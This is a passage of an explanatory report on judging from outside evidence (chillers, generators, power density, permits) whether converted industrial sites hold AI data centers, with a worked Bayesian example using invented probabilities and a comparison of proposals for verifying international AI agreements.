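Next, an air permit lists many generators. Repeating the calculation from the updated probabilities gives the last column of this table. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Start | Probability of chillers | After chillers | Probability of generators | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
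| AI data center | 25% | 0.9 | 46% | 0.8 | 49.5% |
| Other data center | 25% | 0.8 | 41% | 0.9 | 49.5% |
| Bitcoin mine | 25% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| Restarted plant | 25% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The chance that the site is a data center, whether for AI or other computing, has risen from 50% to 99%. But the odds of AI versus other computing are the same as at the start, because the chillers slightly favored AI and the generators favored other computing by the same amount.

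The result therefore depends heavily on the starting chances. If AI had started at 40% and the other three at 20% each, the same two traces would have put AI at 66%, and its whole lead over other data centers would have come from the starting assumption. It is hard to say which assumption is right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to computing other than AI. That figure covers all existing data centers, and the non-AI share is probably much lower among large sites converted in 2026.

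The 0.8 probability that an AI site has a long row of generators also looks too high, now that sites like Hawesville plan very little backup. If it were 0.4, seeing such a row would lower the chance of AI to 33%, and seeing a large chiller yard without one would raise it to 63%.

Multiplying the probabilities is exact only if the two traces are independent under each explanation. Among AI data centers, for example, sites with chillers would have to be just as likely to have generators as sites without them. The traces are not quite independent, because an operator who worries about outages may buy both spare chillers and more generators.

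The independence assumption makes little difference in this example. If an AI site has one trace with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, it has both between 70% and 80% of the time, compared with 72% if the traces are independent. Across every combination of these limits and the matching limits for the other explanations, the chance of AI stays between 44% and 53%, and the chance of a data center stays above 93%.

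Counting one fact twice is a more serious mistake. A photograph and a newspaper story based on it are a single piece of evidence about the chiller yard. Treating them as two would raise the estimated chance of AI from 46% to 54%. Announcements about Lake Mariner carry a similar risk, because most come from TeraWulf or its contractors.

More specific evidence can help distinguish AI computing from other uses. Suppose the probability of finding a job advertisement for the site that mentions direct-to-chip cooling is 0.6 for an AI data center, 0.05 for another data center or a mine, and zero for a restarted plant. If the chance of AI was 49.5% beforehand, finding such an advertisement would raise it to 92%, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to 29%.

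### What could separate AI from other computing

Power density is the most promising clue an outsider might be able to estimate, because AI racks draw many times more power than ordinary ones. Smolaks reports that Applied Digital designed its first AI building at Ellendale for racks of more than 300 kW. If each rack takes up 3 square meters including the aisle, 100 MW of servers would need about 2,100 square meters at 142 kW per rack and 30,000 at 10 kW.

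Dividing a building's cooling capacity by its floor area gives a rough idea of the power density inside. Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar clue, a large cooling tower beside a small building. They write that about 10 MW of AI servers fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, and that large cooling towers are unusual at buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

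Power density is a better sign of AI computing in new buildings than in conversions. A potline hall was sized for its smelting pots, so a small AI installation in a huge hall would look much less dense than it is. Bitcoin mines can also draw a lot of power in a small space, so high density alone does not identify AI computing. The density estimate also depends on the estimate of cooling capacity, which can be wrong by a wide margin if an analyst misidentifies the type of cooling equipment.

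A delivery of servers with AI chips would be close to proof that a site is meant for AI computing, since few companies would buy such expensive machines for anything else. But public customs records would miss many of these deliveries.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so the owner's name often doesn't show who is using a site. To estimate how much computing the leading developers have, Epoch AI relies partly on financial filings and on what the developers disclose about their power capacity. It has less information about single sites. Its entry for Google's data center in Omaha, one of the sites it has studied most closely, still lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

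Evidence that a building holds AI chips doesn't show what kind of AI they run. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers. The chips in a converted smelter could be training one of the world's most capable models, or they could be recommending videos or answering customers' questions for hundreds of small companies.

An inspector inside the building can find out much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes counting the chips, checking their serial numbers or other identifiers, and then comparing the site's power use with what those chips should need. Suppose an operator declares 40,000 chips that need about 2 kW each, including their share of the other equipment, while the meter shows 100 MW of IT power:

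unexplained power = 100 MW − (40,000 × 2 kW) = 20 MW

This could mean that the building holds another 10,000 chips. The building might instead hold ordinary servers, or older chips that use more power than the inspector assumed. The comparison is much less reliable in halls that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other servers.

Bitcoin mining is easier to confirm than most other uses. A mining machine makes an enormous number of attempts to find a number that solves a puzzle, but anyone can check a solution almost instantly. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector can therefore verify mining from its results. The owner of a supposed mine could show the solutions it had found, but these alone would not prove which building they came from.

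### How much AI computing is missing from the list

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 large American sites that it estimated held about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide. By mid-September 2026, the database had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

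The share is the computing power of the listed sites divided by that of all AI chips sold. Both are estimates. Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a building contains, and it derives total sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. The interval is wide, so the unlisted share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

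Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. If the unlisted chips do about as much computing per megawatt as the listed ones:

total = 15.1 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 33 GW

About 18 GW would then be missing from the list, equivalent to 180 of the hypothetical 100 MW sites. The interval runs from 40 to 350 such sites. The true figure may be toward the higher end, because the list concentrates on newer sites and older chips need more power for the same computing.

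Some of the missing share may be computing that can be detected but isn't on Epoch AI's list, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. For example, a well-known cloud building that its owner later filled with AI chips might be easy to find and still not be listed.

The rise from 15% to 46% also suggests that much of the unlisted computing was findable. Epoch AI added dozens of sites using the same kinds of evidence as before, mainly news reports, images and permits. But part of the rise came from growth at sites already on the first list. Colossus 2, Abilene and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, all grew very large in 2026.

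Researchers can also identify the owners of far more chips than they can locate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78%) with a known owner, when the database located only 15%. They think further tracing would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. That 5% is still a rough guess, but it is a better guide to how much computing could be hidden than the 54% missing from Epoch AI's list.

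China is the largest gap in the map. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, and Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Large Chinese sites can still be studied. In November, Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its computing power at 7% of Colossus 2's.

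The list also misses some small sites, and this gap matters more for conversions. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that some are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases. Many bitcoin mines are this small, so a converted mine is more likely than a converted smelter to be missing from the list.

### What verification proposals expect from these traces

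Countries that agreed to limit AI development would want to check that the others were complying. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for doing this. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellite images, five include monitoring of power use, and two include detecting illegal chip trade. The proposals disagree much more about how far to rely on each method than about which methods to include.

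In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect the most from satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. They call these a "valuable starting point" because a country can use them without the other side's permission. Inspections would follow where the other country allowed them. As a precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to plan its inspections under nuclear agreements.

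Their case for customs data is less convincing. They argue that a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need would indicate a violation. That might work for AI chips, which are expensive and have few other uses, but it would not work for transformers or chillers. This method also requires government records that the public mostly can't see. They cite Blue Lantern, an American program, but it checks individual arms exports before and after shipment, which is a much closer look than import totals allow.

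*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over monitoring data centers, partly because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others and an agreement might have to cover small sites that are hard to find. Chips are also closer to what the agreement would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories are needed to make them. However, the report says monitoring data centers might be enough for regulation within one country.

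Baker and colleagues are the most skeptical of distant observation. They treat satellite images, supplier information and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because each is too narrow or too easy to defeat. One method they prefer is checking random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, from the factory until the owner destroys them. That method also includes inspections, but inspectors would look for particular chips rather than suspicious buildings.

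| Proposal | Remote sensing | Supplier and trade information | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A starting point that needs no permission | Customs and financial records could reveal unusual purchases | Check the size and use of a site, with the country's consent |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Can find construction, but is unlikely to identify AI | Follow chips from the factory | Count chips, and could begin almost immediately |
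| Baker and colleagues | A supplement | Suppliers' statements are a supplement, chip custody is a main method | A main method for checking chips, a supplement for finding sites |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | A first filter for large sites | Track every new AI chip | Inspectors have continuing access to monitored sites |

Much of the disagreement depends on how small a site the agreement has to cover. None of these proposals implies that a country could easily overlook the conversion of a 480 MW smelter. But as software and chips improve, the same result takes less computing each year, so an agreement might later have to cover much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail as that happened. They add that inspectors who tracked every new chip would only need to search for the chips that existed when the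 agreement began.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, is more hopeful about data centers because the buildings and their power sources are visible. It suggests that an agreement could require sites, once identified, to produce usage logs. These could show what the computers do, which the chillers and generators don't show.

In the worked example, a government would be 99% sure that the smelter had become a data center but would put the odds that it was for AI at no better than even. That is enough to justify asking about the site but not imposing a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only later a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

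Even a focused investigation can be politically difficult. If the even odds were right, about half of the inspections at such sites would find no AI data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that some of the data centers may run a government's classified networks. A country could therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse an inspection, so a refusal would be hard to interpret.
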